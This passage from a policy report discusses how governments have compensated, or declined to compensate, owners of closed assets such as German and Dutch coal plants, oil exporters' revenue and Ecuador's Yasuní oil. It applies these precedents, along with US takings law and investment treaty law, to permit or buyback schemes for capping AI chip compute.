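Members of the European Union need the European Commission's approval before they subsidize a company. In March 2021, the Commission opened an investigation into the lignite payments. It doubted Germany's assumption that the plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years without the law. Some of the claimed profits lay as far off as 2061. Germany had also used price forecasts from 2018 and left out the fixed costs of mining.

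In October 2022, Germany and RWE changed the deal. RWE agreed to close its three newest units, about 3 gigawatts in all, in 2030 instead of 2038. In return, two older units could run for 15 more months during the energy crisis. The payment stayed at €2.6 billion.

Germany also submitted a new calculation, covering only units closing by March 2025 and profits up to 2026. It put the lost profits at €2.2 billion, while the payment, spread over ten years, was worth €1.7 billion on the same basis. In *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023), the European Commission rejected the profits claimed for 2026 as too speculative, but approved the payment because the remaining €2 billion in lost profits still exceeded it.

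That conclusion depends heavily on the crisis. The new calculation used market prices from shortly before each closure, which were extraordinarily high for several units. Even so, some of the closed units showed no lost profit. If the Commission had based its decision on 2020 prices, RWE might well have looked overpaid.

The Commission approved up to €1.75 billion for LEAG, with lost profits to be calculated later by a formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. About €1.2 billion is for social costs and restoring the mines, World Energy reports. The other €550 million is for lost earnings and can change with market conditions and the carbon price. Leaving that amount adjustable is sensible because LEAG's plants will close in stages between 2028 and 2038, as Clean Energy Wire notes, and nobody knows what electricity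 will cost then.

### What German law required

The Commission also concluded that RWE would have received nothing if Germany had simply ordered the closures. RWE's payment was therefore less than its lost profits but more than the law required. Lost profits and the legal minimum can differ by billions, and a dispute over chips would probably depend on which standard applies.

German law distinguishes expropriation, in which the state takes over someone's property, from rules that limit its use. RWE kept its plants and land, so the coal law only limited their use. Owners normally have to accept such limits without payment unless the burden on them is exceptional, and even then the state should try a transition period before it offers money. The Commission considered several points:

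- **Foreseeability.** Germany had set its first national climate target in 1995. A legal study for the environment ministry concluded that anyone who invested in coal after 2010 should have expected limits.
- **Length of notice.** RWE's two newest units, opened in 2012, had seven and a half years between the October 2022 agreement and their closing date.
- **Remaining use.** RWE could use its sites for other fuels or other purposes. It would also have written off 14 of its 16 units by the time they closed, most of them after about 50 years or more. The two units from 2012 would still have had a book value of about €570 million.
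- **Proportionality.** The public benefit had to justify the burden on owners, and German courts had already ruled that environmental protection can outweigh an owner's interest in using property freely.

One precedent concerns a farmer who built a plant for laying hens with a valid permit and expected to recover the investment over 15 to 20 years. Stricter welfare rules came in before that period ended. Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2009 that owners have no right to be protected from new laws for as long as it takes to recover an investment, particularly if the rules were already under discussion when they invested.

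Nuclear plants were different because a German law had promised their operators that they could still produce specified amounts of electricity. The government broke that promise after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the operators were entitled to compensation. A permit to use a fixed amount of compute for ten years could create the same kind of claim, so a government that expects to tighten the cap should say so in every permit.

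Germany paid coal plant owners to close their plants, partly because its nuclear exit had ended in settlements of more than €2.4 billion. The commission that planned the coal exit also needed a two-thirds majority, which gave each major group a veto, according to Scott and colleagues. In return for payment, the lignite companies waived their right to contest the compensation. The government set aside about €40 billion for the coal regions, roughly eight times what it promised the plant owners.

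### The Netherlands gives notice instead

The Dutch law of December 2019 banned coal in power stations from 2030, with earlier dates for the two oldest plants. Three of the country's plants had opened only around 2015, so their owners could burn coal for about 15 years instead of the 40 or so they had planned. The owners could switch to biomass or another fuel, but the government offered no general compensation.

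The one clear exception was the Hemweg plant in Amsterdam. It had to close almost immediately, and the Dutch government paid its owner, Vattenfall, €52.5 million, in effect to make up for the lack of notice. The plant's capacity was about 630 megawatts, so the payment came to about €83,000 per megawatt, not far from the average price in the German auctions.

RWE demanded about €1.4 billion for its plant at Eemshaven, or around €900,000 per megawatt, and Uniper reportedly wanted up to €1 billion. In 2021 both companies took the Netherlands to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy. They also sued in a Dutch court.

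In November 2022, the District Court of The Hague rejected the companies' claims. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but found this lawful because the companies could have foreseen, when they decided to build, that the state might restrict coal to cut emissions, and because they had a transition period of about ten years to earn money and convert the plants. The court's reasoning is close to the Commission's reading of German law, even though the Dutch plants were much newer than most of RWE's lignite units.

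The arbitrations ended without a ruling on whether the Netherlands owed anything. Uniper nearly collapsed in 2022 when Russia cut off its gas, and the German government made dropping the Dutch case a condition of its rescue. In 2023, Germany's highest civil court ruled that such a claim by a company from one EU country against the government of another was inadmissible under EU law, and RWE withdrew. The Dutch approach survived, but the outcome is little guide to how arbitrators would treat a company from outside the EU.

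### Seizing chips or restricting them under American law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If the government seized an AI data center, it would have to pay the market value. The rule also covers movable goods. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop without paying for it.

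A cap would usually leave the chips with their owner but restrict how they may be used. Courts judge most such restrictions by the test in Penn Central v. New York City (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it. The Supreme Court weighed the size of the loss, how far the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. The owner could still run the station at a profit and transfer some of its building rights to nearby sites, so the city owed no compensation.

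Owners seldom win under this test, even when they lose a great deal. In a much older case, Hadacheck v. Sebastian (1915), a brickyard owner received no compensation after Los Angeles banned brickmaking in the neighborhood, although he said the value of his land had dropped from $800,000 to $60,000.

Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992) created an exception. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already forbade that use. But the Court added that owners of movable property should expect that new rules might make it worthless, at least where the property is for sale or manufacture. Chips are movable property, and the land under a data center would rarely lose every use.

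Andrus v. Allard (1979) is even less encouraging for chip owners. Federal law banned the sale of eagle feathers, including those that traders had acquired legally before the ban. The traders could still keep them, give them away or charge people to see them. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the ban wasn't a taking, although it had destroyed the feathers' most profitable use. A company that couldn't sell its chips, or could run them only for certain work, would be in a similar position.

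Under these precedents, a training-run cap would probably give American owners no right to payment, since they could still serve customers. A stock cap that permanently idled new chips would give them a better case. Their loss could be nearly total, and they could argue that they had no reason to expect the cap while Washington was encouraging construction. The government would reply that it was preventing a danger to the public, and no court has decided a case like this. A pause would be easier to defend than a permanent ban, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium at Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

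Physical intrusion is riskier for the government. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Court held that California had to pay farms because it gave union organizers a right to enter their land, but it exempted reasonable health and safety inspections. The on-site inspections in the MIRI draft might fit that exception. Forcing small owners to move their chips to a site the government controls would look much more like a seizure.

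### Claims under investment treaties

Investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration instead of its courts. At least 2,608 are in force, according to *AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for companies that might bring such claims. The firm advertises its services in the guide and has reason to stress the risks, but it is careful about what a claimant has to prove.

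Most of these treaties require states to pay for expropriation, including indirect expropriation, as when a state revokes a permit and the investment loses its value. Many also guarantee "fair and equitable treatment", which arbitrators have used to protect investors from arbitrary conduct and broken promises. Arbitrators usually award money to a successful claimant and wouldn't normally order a government to let the chips run again. A cap could therefore stay in force even if investors won their claims, but the government could owe them a lot of money.

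Owners have the strongest claims when a government has made them a specific promise. Spain guaranteed solar and wind producers a fixed price for their power, then cut their returns after the 2008 financial crisis. Investors brought more than 50 cases and have won most of those decided so far. One tribunal awarded the German company E.ON €300 million. Tribunals were more willing to side with Spain when an investor had relied only on general legislation. A data center with a written promise of tax relief or power from the host government would therefore have a better claim than one that had relied only on encouraging speeches.

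A government that pauses an industry because of scientific uncertainty also has to try to resolve it. Ontario imposed a moratorium on offshore wind farms for this reason, although Windstream Energy already had a contract to sell power from one. A tribunal found that the government had done little to settle the scientific questions and had left the company's position unresolved, and it awarded Windstream 25.2 million Canadian dollars. An open-ended AI pause without a research program could draw the same criticism.

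Owners can get compensation without a verdict. Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion from Germany over the nuclear exit and settled in 2021 for €1.425 billion, a third of that amount.

Arbitrators also allow for genuine regulation in the public interest, and many newer treaties have exceptions for essential security. Some of these treaties let each government judge for itself whether an exception applies. Huawei is testing these limits in a pending case against Sweden, which excluded the company's equipment from 5G networks on security grounds. A cap that applied equally to domestic and foreign owners would be far easier to defend than one that exempted a national champion.

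### Which owners could use them

An American company can't bring an investment-treaty claim against the United States, so these treaties wouldn't protect most owners of the world's AI chips at home. They can protect American data centers abroad, but only in some countries. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with China, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. A company might still be protected if it invests through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host. But many treaties exclude shell companies, and a claim may be rejected as an abuse of process if the company restructured when the dispute was already foreseeable, as it may be once governments are openly negotiating a cap.

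Lenders might have their own claims, since many treaties cover loans and bonds. Technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data-center spending off their balance sheets in under two years, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*. Each lender and part-owner in these deals would need a treaty that covers it and proof of its own loss.

Investors who win an arbitration award against a state do not always collect it. Quinn Emanuel cites a study of awards under the main arbitration convention that found states paid or settled in about 90% of the cases with a known outcome. But by 2023 Spain alone had not paid 15 awards worth at least $1.3 billion.

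### How an agreement could limit claims

Advance notice is the simplest protection, and it works especially well for chips because they lose value quickly. A chip bought on the day of the announcement and written off in equal yearly amounts over five years would lose 60% of its book value in three years. It would be fully written off before the end of a notice period as long as RWE's seven and a half years. The building around it, written off over 20 years, would still have 85% of its book value after three years and 62.5% after seven and a half. Owners who bought more chips after the announcement would have trouble claiming they were not warned.

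But people who want a cap because they fear a catastrophe within a few years can't wait that long, and the MIRI draft allows immediate emergency cuts. An agreement could partly make up for short notice by stating from the start that the limits will fall, and by how much they might fall in an emergency, so that nobody could reasonably expect today's limit to last.

Member states could also agree that measures required by the cap don't violate the investment treaties among them. That wouldn't bind countries outside the agreement, whose investors could still bring claims under those countries' treaties with member states. Leaving a treaty doesn't always prevent claims either. Germany and the Netherlands have left the Energy Charter Treaty, but it protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. EU law does, however, block claims by investors from one EU country against another.

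An international agreement also can't remove American owners' rights under the Fifth Amendment, because the Constitution outranks treaties. The government would need the owners to waive those claims. RWE and LEAG waived their own legal claims in return for billions. A company with a weak claim should accept much less, but one that could delay the agreement in court might hold out for more.

All of these rights belong to investors, and a government can't use them to recover what its country loses by joining a cap. If the United States joined one, no court or tribunal would make China pay for America's lost tax revenue, slower growth or smaller lead in AI. State-owned investors are a partial exception. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, could claim against Germany because it owned power plants there. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund with a stake in a foreign data center might also be able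 to claim if a treaty covered it, but only for that stake and not for the AI industry its government had hoped to build at home.

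## Oil exporters and the demand to be paid for lost revenue

For more than thirty years, oil-exporting governments have asked for compensation for what their countries lose when others cut emissions, though no court would award it. They base their claim on the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty behind the yearly climate summits. The claim has led to many meetings but so far no compensation. In 2007, Ecuador instead offered to leave the oil in one part of the Amazon underground for a stated price.

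### What the treaty promised

Article 4.8 of the convention requires members to consider what developing countries need, including possible funding and insurance, because of climate change or "response measures", the policies that governments adopt to limit it. Its list of countries that deserve special attention includes small islands and economies that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels. Article 4.10 makes a similar point about the exporters. But members only have to consider these concerns, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 April 2015* (2015) explains, so a government can consider a claim without paying anything.

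Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries "shall strive" to limit the harm their climate policies do to other countries. Arab oil states cited this clause when they demanded compensation, according to edie. Industrial countries thought the clause was meant for the poorest countries and ruled out paying for lost oil exports. American negotiators went into the 2000 summit willing to help exporters diversify, but not to compensate them for hypothetical losses.

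Saudi Arabia repeated its demand to be paid for lost revenue in 2009. Its oil revenue had just risen by 37% in a year, to $281 billion, according to the Deccan Herald. If climate policy had lowered that revenue by 5%, the loss would have been $14 billion, more than three times what the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has authorized in 35 years. The loss would also have been less than a fifth of that year's increase, so nobody could have separated it from ordinary swings in the oil price.

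Instead of money, the exporters got a forum for discussing response measures and, in 2018, a committee of experts to study them. The forum is still contentious. Countries couldn't agree on a decision about it at the November 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, published by the advocacy group Third World Network.

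### The exporters' own case

The exporters do depend on oil. Oil and gas bring in half of Saudi Arabia's GDP and 70% of its export income, according to CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), a paper by social scientists who are very critical of the country. Luomi's *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar* (2009) describes the Saudi political system as dependent on oil revenue to survive. OPEC, the exporters' organization, agrees that its members need other industries. OPEC's *Input to the KCI* (2020) estimates the harm by comparing its own forecast of oil demand with a path that keeps warming below 2°C. That is the right kind of comparison, but OPEC has a reason to forecast high demand, since every extra barrel in the forecast increases the estimated loss.

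The exporters also complain that climate policy discriminates against oil, and the choice of policy matters a great deal to them. Suppose they sell 100 barrels at $80 each, with costs of $10 a barrel, and the world wants to cut its use to 80 barrels. Customers will buy 80 barrels if the price rises to $110.

| Policy | Customers pay | Exporters receive | Exporters' profit | Importers' tax revenue |
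|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $80 | $80 | $7,000 | $0 |
| Exporters limit output | $110 | $110 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Importers tax oil at $40 a barrel | $110 | $70 | $4,800 | $3,200 |

Both policies cut oil use equally, but exporters gain from one and lose from the other. Revenue from the American tax on CFCs at least stayed in the producers' own country, while revenue from a tax on oil goes to governments in Europe or Japan.

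Governments in rich countries pay for such losses at home. Germany compensated its coal regions, whose people vote in German elections, but it has never offered Iraq or Nigeria anything comparable for the oil that Germans stop buying.

There are good arguments against compensating oil exporters for lost revenue. Exporters have had notice since 1992, much longer than RWE had to close its newest lignite plants. By 2008, Saudi oil revenue was more than four times its 2002 level, so the country had plenty of money to diversify. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, compared the Saudi demand to the tobacco industry asking for compensation for lost sales as part of a settlement over smoking. Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, wrote that most people saw the idea as an insult to small island states, which stand to lose far more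 from warming.

A poor exporter with few savings has a much stronger claim to compensation than Saudi Arabia. But the exporters negotiated together, so the richest of them came to represent the whole demand.

### How one demand delayed others

Article 4.8 deals with the effects of climate change and of climate policy in the same sentence, so OPEC members could argue that the talks had to make equal progress on both. In practice, money to help poor countries cope with droughts and floods had to wait for progress on lost oil income. A report by the conservation group WWF describes OPEC as holding this issue hostage, to the frustration of other developing countries in the same negotiating bloc. Schmidt told reporters that the tactic had held up such funding for years.

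The climate convention's members never adopted a procedure for majority votes on substance, so decisions need consensus, which made it easy for oil exporters to block them. *Saudi Arabia actively undermines Cop30 deal* (2025), by ADHRB, a group that campaigns on human rights in the Gulf, reports that Saudi Arabia has blocked attempts to introduce majority voting. At the 2025 summit in Brazil, more than half of the countries wanted the final agreement to mention phasing out fossil fuels. According to the same article, the Saudi delegate warned that any text aimed at his country's oil industry would end the consensus.

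A country can hold up a proposal without openly rejecting it, because under the draft rules that the talks follow, an unfinished item moves to the agenda of the next session. Chatterjee and Kung report that this happened to three items in Antalya, including one on how the talks make decisions.

Countries that want to cut fossil fuels can also block an agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that in Antalya the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main text, which had no clear reference to cutting fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for the collapse, and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults.

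### Did they want the money?

Some scholars think the main purpose of the demand was to prevent an agreement. In *Striving for No*, Depledge (2008), who once worked for the UN climate secretariat, uses Saudi Arabia as the example of a country that joins negotiations to obstruct them. She ends by asking whether the country might be moving beyond obstruction. Fifteen years later, the CSSN paper found little sign of that, even though Saudi Arabia was getting hotter and its groundwater was falling.

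The CSSN paper also describes disputing new climate science as a core strategy of Saudi envoys. This is hard to reconcile with a sincere claim for compensation. A country that expected payment would want everyone to accept the science, because strong climate policies would entitle it to the money.

Luomi lists compensation as one pillar of the Saudi position, alongside preserving oil revenue and avoiding commitments. On this reading, Saudi Arabia would have accepted compensation but would have preferred no agreement. The Kingdom of Saudi Arabia (2024) calls its own approach "constructive" in a written statement to the International Court of Justice.

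The exporters surely did fear losing income, whatever the purpose of their demand for payment. Nobody knows whether payment would have changed Saudi Arabia's position, because no industrial country ever made an offer. *OPEC and Climate Change*, a policy report, argues for working constructively with the exporters, starting from a better understanding of their interests. That is sensible, but an offer large enough to matter to Saudi Arabia would have been very hard to get through any parliament.

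### Ecuador names a price

Ecuador's demand was much more specific. In 2007, President Rafael Correa told the UN General Assembly that his country would leave 846 million barrels of oil in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon, if other countries contributed at least $3.6 billion. According to a document from the Convention on Biological Diversity, the oil made up 20% of Ecuador's reserves and the sum was half the revenue the state would lose.

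The UN Development Programme (UNDP 2013) valued the oil at $7.2 billion in 2007 prices. That is about $8.50 a barrel, far below the market price, so the figure is presumably net of production costs and discounted because the income would have arrived years later. Ecuador was asking for $4.26 a barrel. It expected to avoid about 400 million tons of carbon dioxide, so the price was $9 a ton. The real price would have been higher, since customers would have bought some replacement oil elsewhere. If other producers had replaced half of the oil, the price would have been $18 a ton, which is still low.

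UNDP and Ecuador set up a trust fund in August 2010. Three years later, Ecuador had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of what it wanted, and the fundraising team had spent $7.3 million. Donors had pledged another $116 million, according to the campaign group Amazon Watch. Correa gave up in August 2013 and said in a speech that "we weren't asking for charity" (PBS, 2013).

Potential donors had several reasons to hold back. The whole world would share the climate benefit, so each country could hope that another would pay. A large payment to Ecuador would have encouraged every other oil state to ask for one. Donors also had to trust that no later government would drill. Ecuador promised to return the money if one did, but it had defaulted on some of its foreign bonds in 2008.

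### The vote to stop, and the oil since

Amazon Watch reported that polls had shown 90% of Ecuadorians in favor of leaving the oil in the ground, but the National Assembly approved drilling in 2013 and production began in 2016. On August 20, 2023, Ecuadorians voted in a referendum to stop production, this time without receiving anything from abroad in return. The measure passed with 58.95% of the vote (Morales 2024, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*).

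The Constitutional Court gave the government until August 2024 to close the site. That month the government shut one of 247 wells and asked for another five years and five months, the Associated Press reported. It estimated that closure would cost more than $1.3 billion and planned to take all the wells offline by December 2029, according to Mining Weekly's *Ecuador starts to shut down oil drilling on nature reserve*. The state oil company, Petroecuador, had closed 10 wells by the end of 2024 and planned to close 48 more in 2025, according to AméricaEconomía's *Yasuní ITT* (2025). Two years after the vote, the number of closed wells was still 10, CuencaHighLife reported.

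To explain the delay, the government told the court that closing every well within a year would damage the environment and that it lacked the staff and money. It later cited the country's security crisis, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered Ecuador to carry out the referendum result, partly to protect two Indigenous groups who live in isolation nearby. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the site still produced more than 44,000 barrels a day in 2025, or 9.4% of the country's oil.

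Production averaged 43,000 barrels a day in the first four months of 2026, just 3.6% less than a year earlier (Richani, *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*, 2026). At $70 a barrel, that is about $1.1 billion a year before costs, so a year's delay brings in nearly as much as the government says closure would cost. In August, members of the Waorani, an Indigenous people of the region, demanded faster closure (La República, *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero*, 2026). In early September, a blown fuse set off emergency shutdowns at 161 wells (Silva, *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*, 2026), far more than the government had closed in three years. The oil was flowing again later that month (Amazon Watch, *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows*, 2026).

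It is unclear whether $3.6 billion would have kept the oil in the ground. Ecuador's government has delayed obeying its voters and two courts, so it might also have broken a contract with foreign donors, particularly after spending their money. But the original plan would have given it money to replace the lost income, which the vote did not. At the production rates above, Ecuador has extracted only about a fifth of the 846 million barrels, so donors could still pay to leave the rest in the ground.

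### Owners of threatened assets on both sides

Saudi Arabia tries to stop other countries from cutting emissions because its oil would lose value if they did. Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, argue that this kind of conflict is the main one in climate politics. Many researchers have instead explained slow progress on climate change as free riding, in which each country hopes to benefit from cuts that others pay for. Free riding doesn't explain Saudi Arabia's opposition, since a free rider would be glad if everyone else cut emissions.

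One theory of climate politics divides asset owners into two groups. Owners of "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields and coal plants, stand to lose from climate policy, while owners of "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as beach houses and fisheries, stand to lose from climate change itself. In this theory, each group pushes for policies that protect its own property at the other's expense. The theory also counts workers' skills as assets, so a coal miner who can't easily move to another job belongs to the first group.

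The theory also assumes that valuable assets bring political power. Owners can spend money on lobbying, and politicians avoid harming a large industry even when it doesn't lobby. A policy that makes oil fields less valuable therefore weakens the people who would oppose the next policy. Opposition could collapse if governments keep such policies long enough, but policy may swing back and forth if neither side becomes dominant.

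Colgan and colleagues make several predictions:

- Fossil fuel owners organize first, because they are few and have a lot to lose. Owners of vulnerable property follow as the damage becomes visible.
- Some owners switch sides as the mix of what they own changes. Carmakers that invest in electric cars, for example, begin to support rules they used to resist.
- When enough owners switch, a whole industry group or country changes its position, and this persuades more owners to follow.
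- The fight gets more bitter when one side could lose everything, as a mining town could if its mine closes.
- Countries adopt very different policies, and those with strict ones put tariffs on goods from the others.

Much of the evidence in the article fits. The five largest private oil companies were spending more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. In 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets asked the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement, saying that their investments depended on it. Crab fishermen in California sued thirty fossil fuel companies over damage to their fisheries. The EU had announced a tariff based on carbon emissions, which it has since adopted, and developing countries were complaining about it in Antalya. DuPont also seems to have switched sides when it changed its mind about CFCs.

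But it is easy to find examples that don't fit the theory. Norway is rich in oil yet fairly supportive of climate policy, which Colgan and colleagues attribute to its culture and politics, and to its habit of moving oil money into a national investment fund that can own any kind of asset. The Arab negotiating group includes very vulnerable countries such as Somalia and Yemen as well as the big exporters, as the Arab Reform Initiative's *A MENA Agenda for COP30* points out, yet the group opposed any commitment to end the use of fossil fuels. In Antalya, some small island states and some of the poorest countries also declined to support a plan for moving away from these fuels, according to Chatterjee and Kung, who rely on unnamed sources. If they are right, some of the countries with the most to lose from warming did not act as the theory predicts, perhaps because they cared more about aid,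 cheap energy or unity with other developing countries.

Ecuador only partly fits the theory. The government and the state oil company have defended a valuable asset, as the theory predicts. But most voters chose to give up the oil without payment, and few of them can have done so to protect property from climate change.

A deeper problem is that most countries and large investors own both kinds of assets, so almost any behavior can be explained afterwards unless somebody measures the balance beforehand. Owners also have to know they are at risk, and many owners of coastal property didn't for a long time. E-International Relations' *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, a response by another scholar, calls the argument inspiring but limited.

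The balance of power has also shifted more slowly than supporters of climate policy might have hoped. Green (2025) writes in *Existential Politics* that three decades of international rules have achieved little. Fossil fuel owners are still fighting climate policy, and the owners of wind farms, solar factories and other green assets are fewer and politically weak.

The 2021 article leaves open whether governments should pay the losers. It suggests that a government could take over the pensions of dying coal companies or guarantee an income to workers who can't retrain. It also warns that owners who expect a better offer later have a reason to refuse the first one, which would apply to owners of AI chips as much as to owners of oil. In her book, Green is more skeptical of policies that cater to fossil fuel owners. She would use international rules on tax, finance and trade to create more owners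 of green assets and to restrain fossil fuel owners. Fossil fuel owners would oppose those rules too.

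## How a payment or permit scheme for chips could work

Governments have paid for some of the assets they closed and have wiped out the value of others without paying anything. The cases differ most in how fast the owners had to stop and whether they could do anything else with what they owned:

| Asset | Time to close | Other use | Who paid whom | Effect on consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin machines in China, 2021 | Weeks | Same work abroad | Nobody | China acted alone |
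| Nvidia's H20 chips, 2025 | Days | A few other buyers | Nvidia agreed to pay Washington 15% of licensed sales | The United States acted alone |
| Warships, 1922 | Months to a few years | A few became carriers | Each government paid its own contractors | Exemptions and security promises mattered more than cash |
| Weapons uranium, 1993–2013 | 20 years | Reactor fuel | American power companies paid Russia; Ukraine received fuel | Crucial for Ukraine |
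| CFC factories, 1989–2010 | 6–20 years | Substitutes | Rich countries paid developing ones and Russia | Needed for China and India, not for DuPont |
| German coal plants, 2020–2038 | Up to 18 years | Gas or biomass | Taxpayers paid owners | Bought off lawsuits and a domestic veto |
| Dutch coal plants, 2019–2030 | 10 years | Biomass | Taxpayers paid for one early closure | Owners sued and got nothing |
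| Oil under Yasuní, since 2007 | Unfinished | None | Donors gave 0.37% of the price | Voters chose closure anyway |
| Oil exporters' revenue, since 1992 | No closure | None | Nobody | Exporters kept blocking |

Money helped to win over a reluctant government in only a few of these cases, mainly Ukraine, China and India. Each time, richer countries provided most of the money. Russia sold the uranium at roughly the market price. The other payments covered the cost of closing a plant or part of the lost income, and no owner received everything it had hoped to earn.

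Chips differ from these assets, and the differences make compensation both easier and harder. A coal plant can run for 40 years, but a chip loses most of its value in about five, so a short delay can replace much of the payment. An owner can also move a chip from training to serving customers by changing its software, whereas turning a battlecruiser into a carrier took years.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up 60% of all the compute ever sold, so any estimate of a buyback's cost goes out of date within months.

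The owners are also richer than almost anyone who might pay them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026. That is more than the yearly budget of India's central government and about 170 times what the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund authorized in 35 years.

### Dividing permits between two states

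Under a stock cap, governments could give out free permits to run chips and issue fewer each year. The hard part is deciding who gets them. Suppose State A has 40 million H100-equivalents and 300 million people, while State B has 10 million and 1.2 billion people. State A's chips produce 80 units of AI services a year. State B uses its chips better and produces 30 units. The two agree to run 30 million H100-equivalents between them in the first year and to cut the total by a third in each later year.

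| Basis for permits | State A, year 1 | State B, year 1 | State A, year 3 | State B, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past holdings | 24.0m | 6.0m | 10.7m | 2.7m |
| Output (benchmark) | 21.8m | 8.2m | 9.7m | 3.6m |
| Population | 6.0m | 24.0m | 2.7m | 10.7m |

If the permits follow past holdings, State A keeps its four-to-one lead however far the cap falls. Benchmarking moves about 2 million permits to State B in the first year because State B gets more work out of each chip. To stay within the cap, the two states have to set the standard rate at about 270,000 H100-equivalents per unit of output, which is stricter than the rate even State B achieves.

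Allotting permits by population would reverse the lead, giving State B 14 million more permits than chips. If it could sell the spare permits for $5,000 a year each, State A would pay it $70 billion in the first year to keep half of its chips running.

The real gap is wider than in this example. Epoch AI's customs data shows that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, and about 10% in China, which has 17%. No American government would sign a treaty that allotted compute by population. It would be just as hard to get a country such as India to accept allotments based on past holdings, because its late start would leave it with a permanently small share.

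When companies in one country trade permits, the permits go to whoever can use them best, but trade between rival states would let one of them buy a lead that the treaty was supposed to prevent. If states can't sell permits abroad, though, a permit is worth little to a country without chips, and allotment by population loses most of its appeal to the countries it is meant to help. Trading doesn't suit a training-run cap at all, since a developer could buy enough permits for a forbidden run.

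### A permit formula for AI companies

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose free, tradable permits for AI companies. Their aim is to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and they take the formula from carbon markets:

Permits = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations a company performs to serve its customers. The benchmark is a standard amount of energy per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a regulator could raise it to reward clean power or lower it to punish a company that broke the rules. Suppose a company performs 100 operations and the benchmark is one unit of energy per operation, so it gets 100 permits. If it needs only 80, it can sell 20, and if its older chips need 125, it has to buy 25.

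Under grandfathering, each company would instead get a fraction of its past use, so a company that had wasted compute would get more than if it had been efficient. Bornstein and Bedi reject grandfathering in one sentence, citing studies which found that it does less to encourage investment in efficient technology and that policymakers prefer other methods.

The scheme would need big changes to work as a falling cap. It covers only running finished models, because Bornstein and Bedi think a limit on all compute used for development would be too harsh. It also sets no limit on output, so a company that doubles its operations gets twice as many permits.

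That second feature also weakens the paper's main mathematical result, a proof that a company facing a permit price will perform fewer operations. The proof treats the company's allotment as fixed. But under the paper's formula, a company that exactly meets the benchmark receives one new permit for every permit it uses, so the permit price gives it no reason to cut back. A company that needs only 80% of the benchmark would earn spare permits with every extra operation and would want to run more. If regulators calculated output as an average over past years, as the EU does in its carbon market, the company would still get this reward, only later.

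A compute agreement could fix this by setting the total first and then lowering the benchmark until the permits fit within it, as in the two-state example. It would also need a better measure of output than operations, because an owner could earn permits by running its chips on worthless work. Counting the words a model produces has a similar flaw, since a small model can produce many words with little compute.

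Bornstein and Bedi want the permits to be free because they expect that charging for them would drive companies to countries without a cap. That worry is reasonable for a single country but much weaker under an agreement that includes every state able to host a large data center.

### What carbon permits did for profits

The European Union has given companies free carbon permits since 2005, and its experience shows that free permits can easily overcompensate them. Until 2012, both power companies and heavy industry received permits for more than they emitted, according to Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026).

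Most of the windfall probably came from customers, though. A steelmaker that gets a €20 permit for free can either sell it or use it to make steel. Using it means giving up the €20 from a sale, so the company raises the price of the steel by as much as €20, just as it would if it had bought the permit.

CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS* puts the extra profits of 15 industries in 19 countries at between €30 billion and more than €50 billion from 2008 to 2019. Iron and steel companies made €11.9–16.1 billion of that. *The Phantom Leakage* (2021), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, uses country figures from this study. In those figures, about €46 billion of a €51 billion total appears to have come from higher prices. The rest came from surplus permits and cheap foreign credits. Bruegel gives a lower range for the same study, €26–46 billion, perhaps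 because it counts only the part from higher prices. All of these totals depend on assumptions, because nobody can directly observe how much of a steel price reflects carbon costs.

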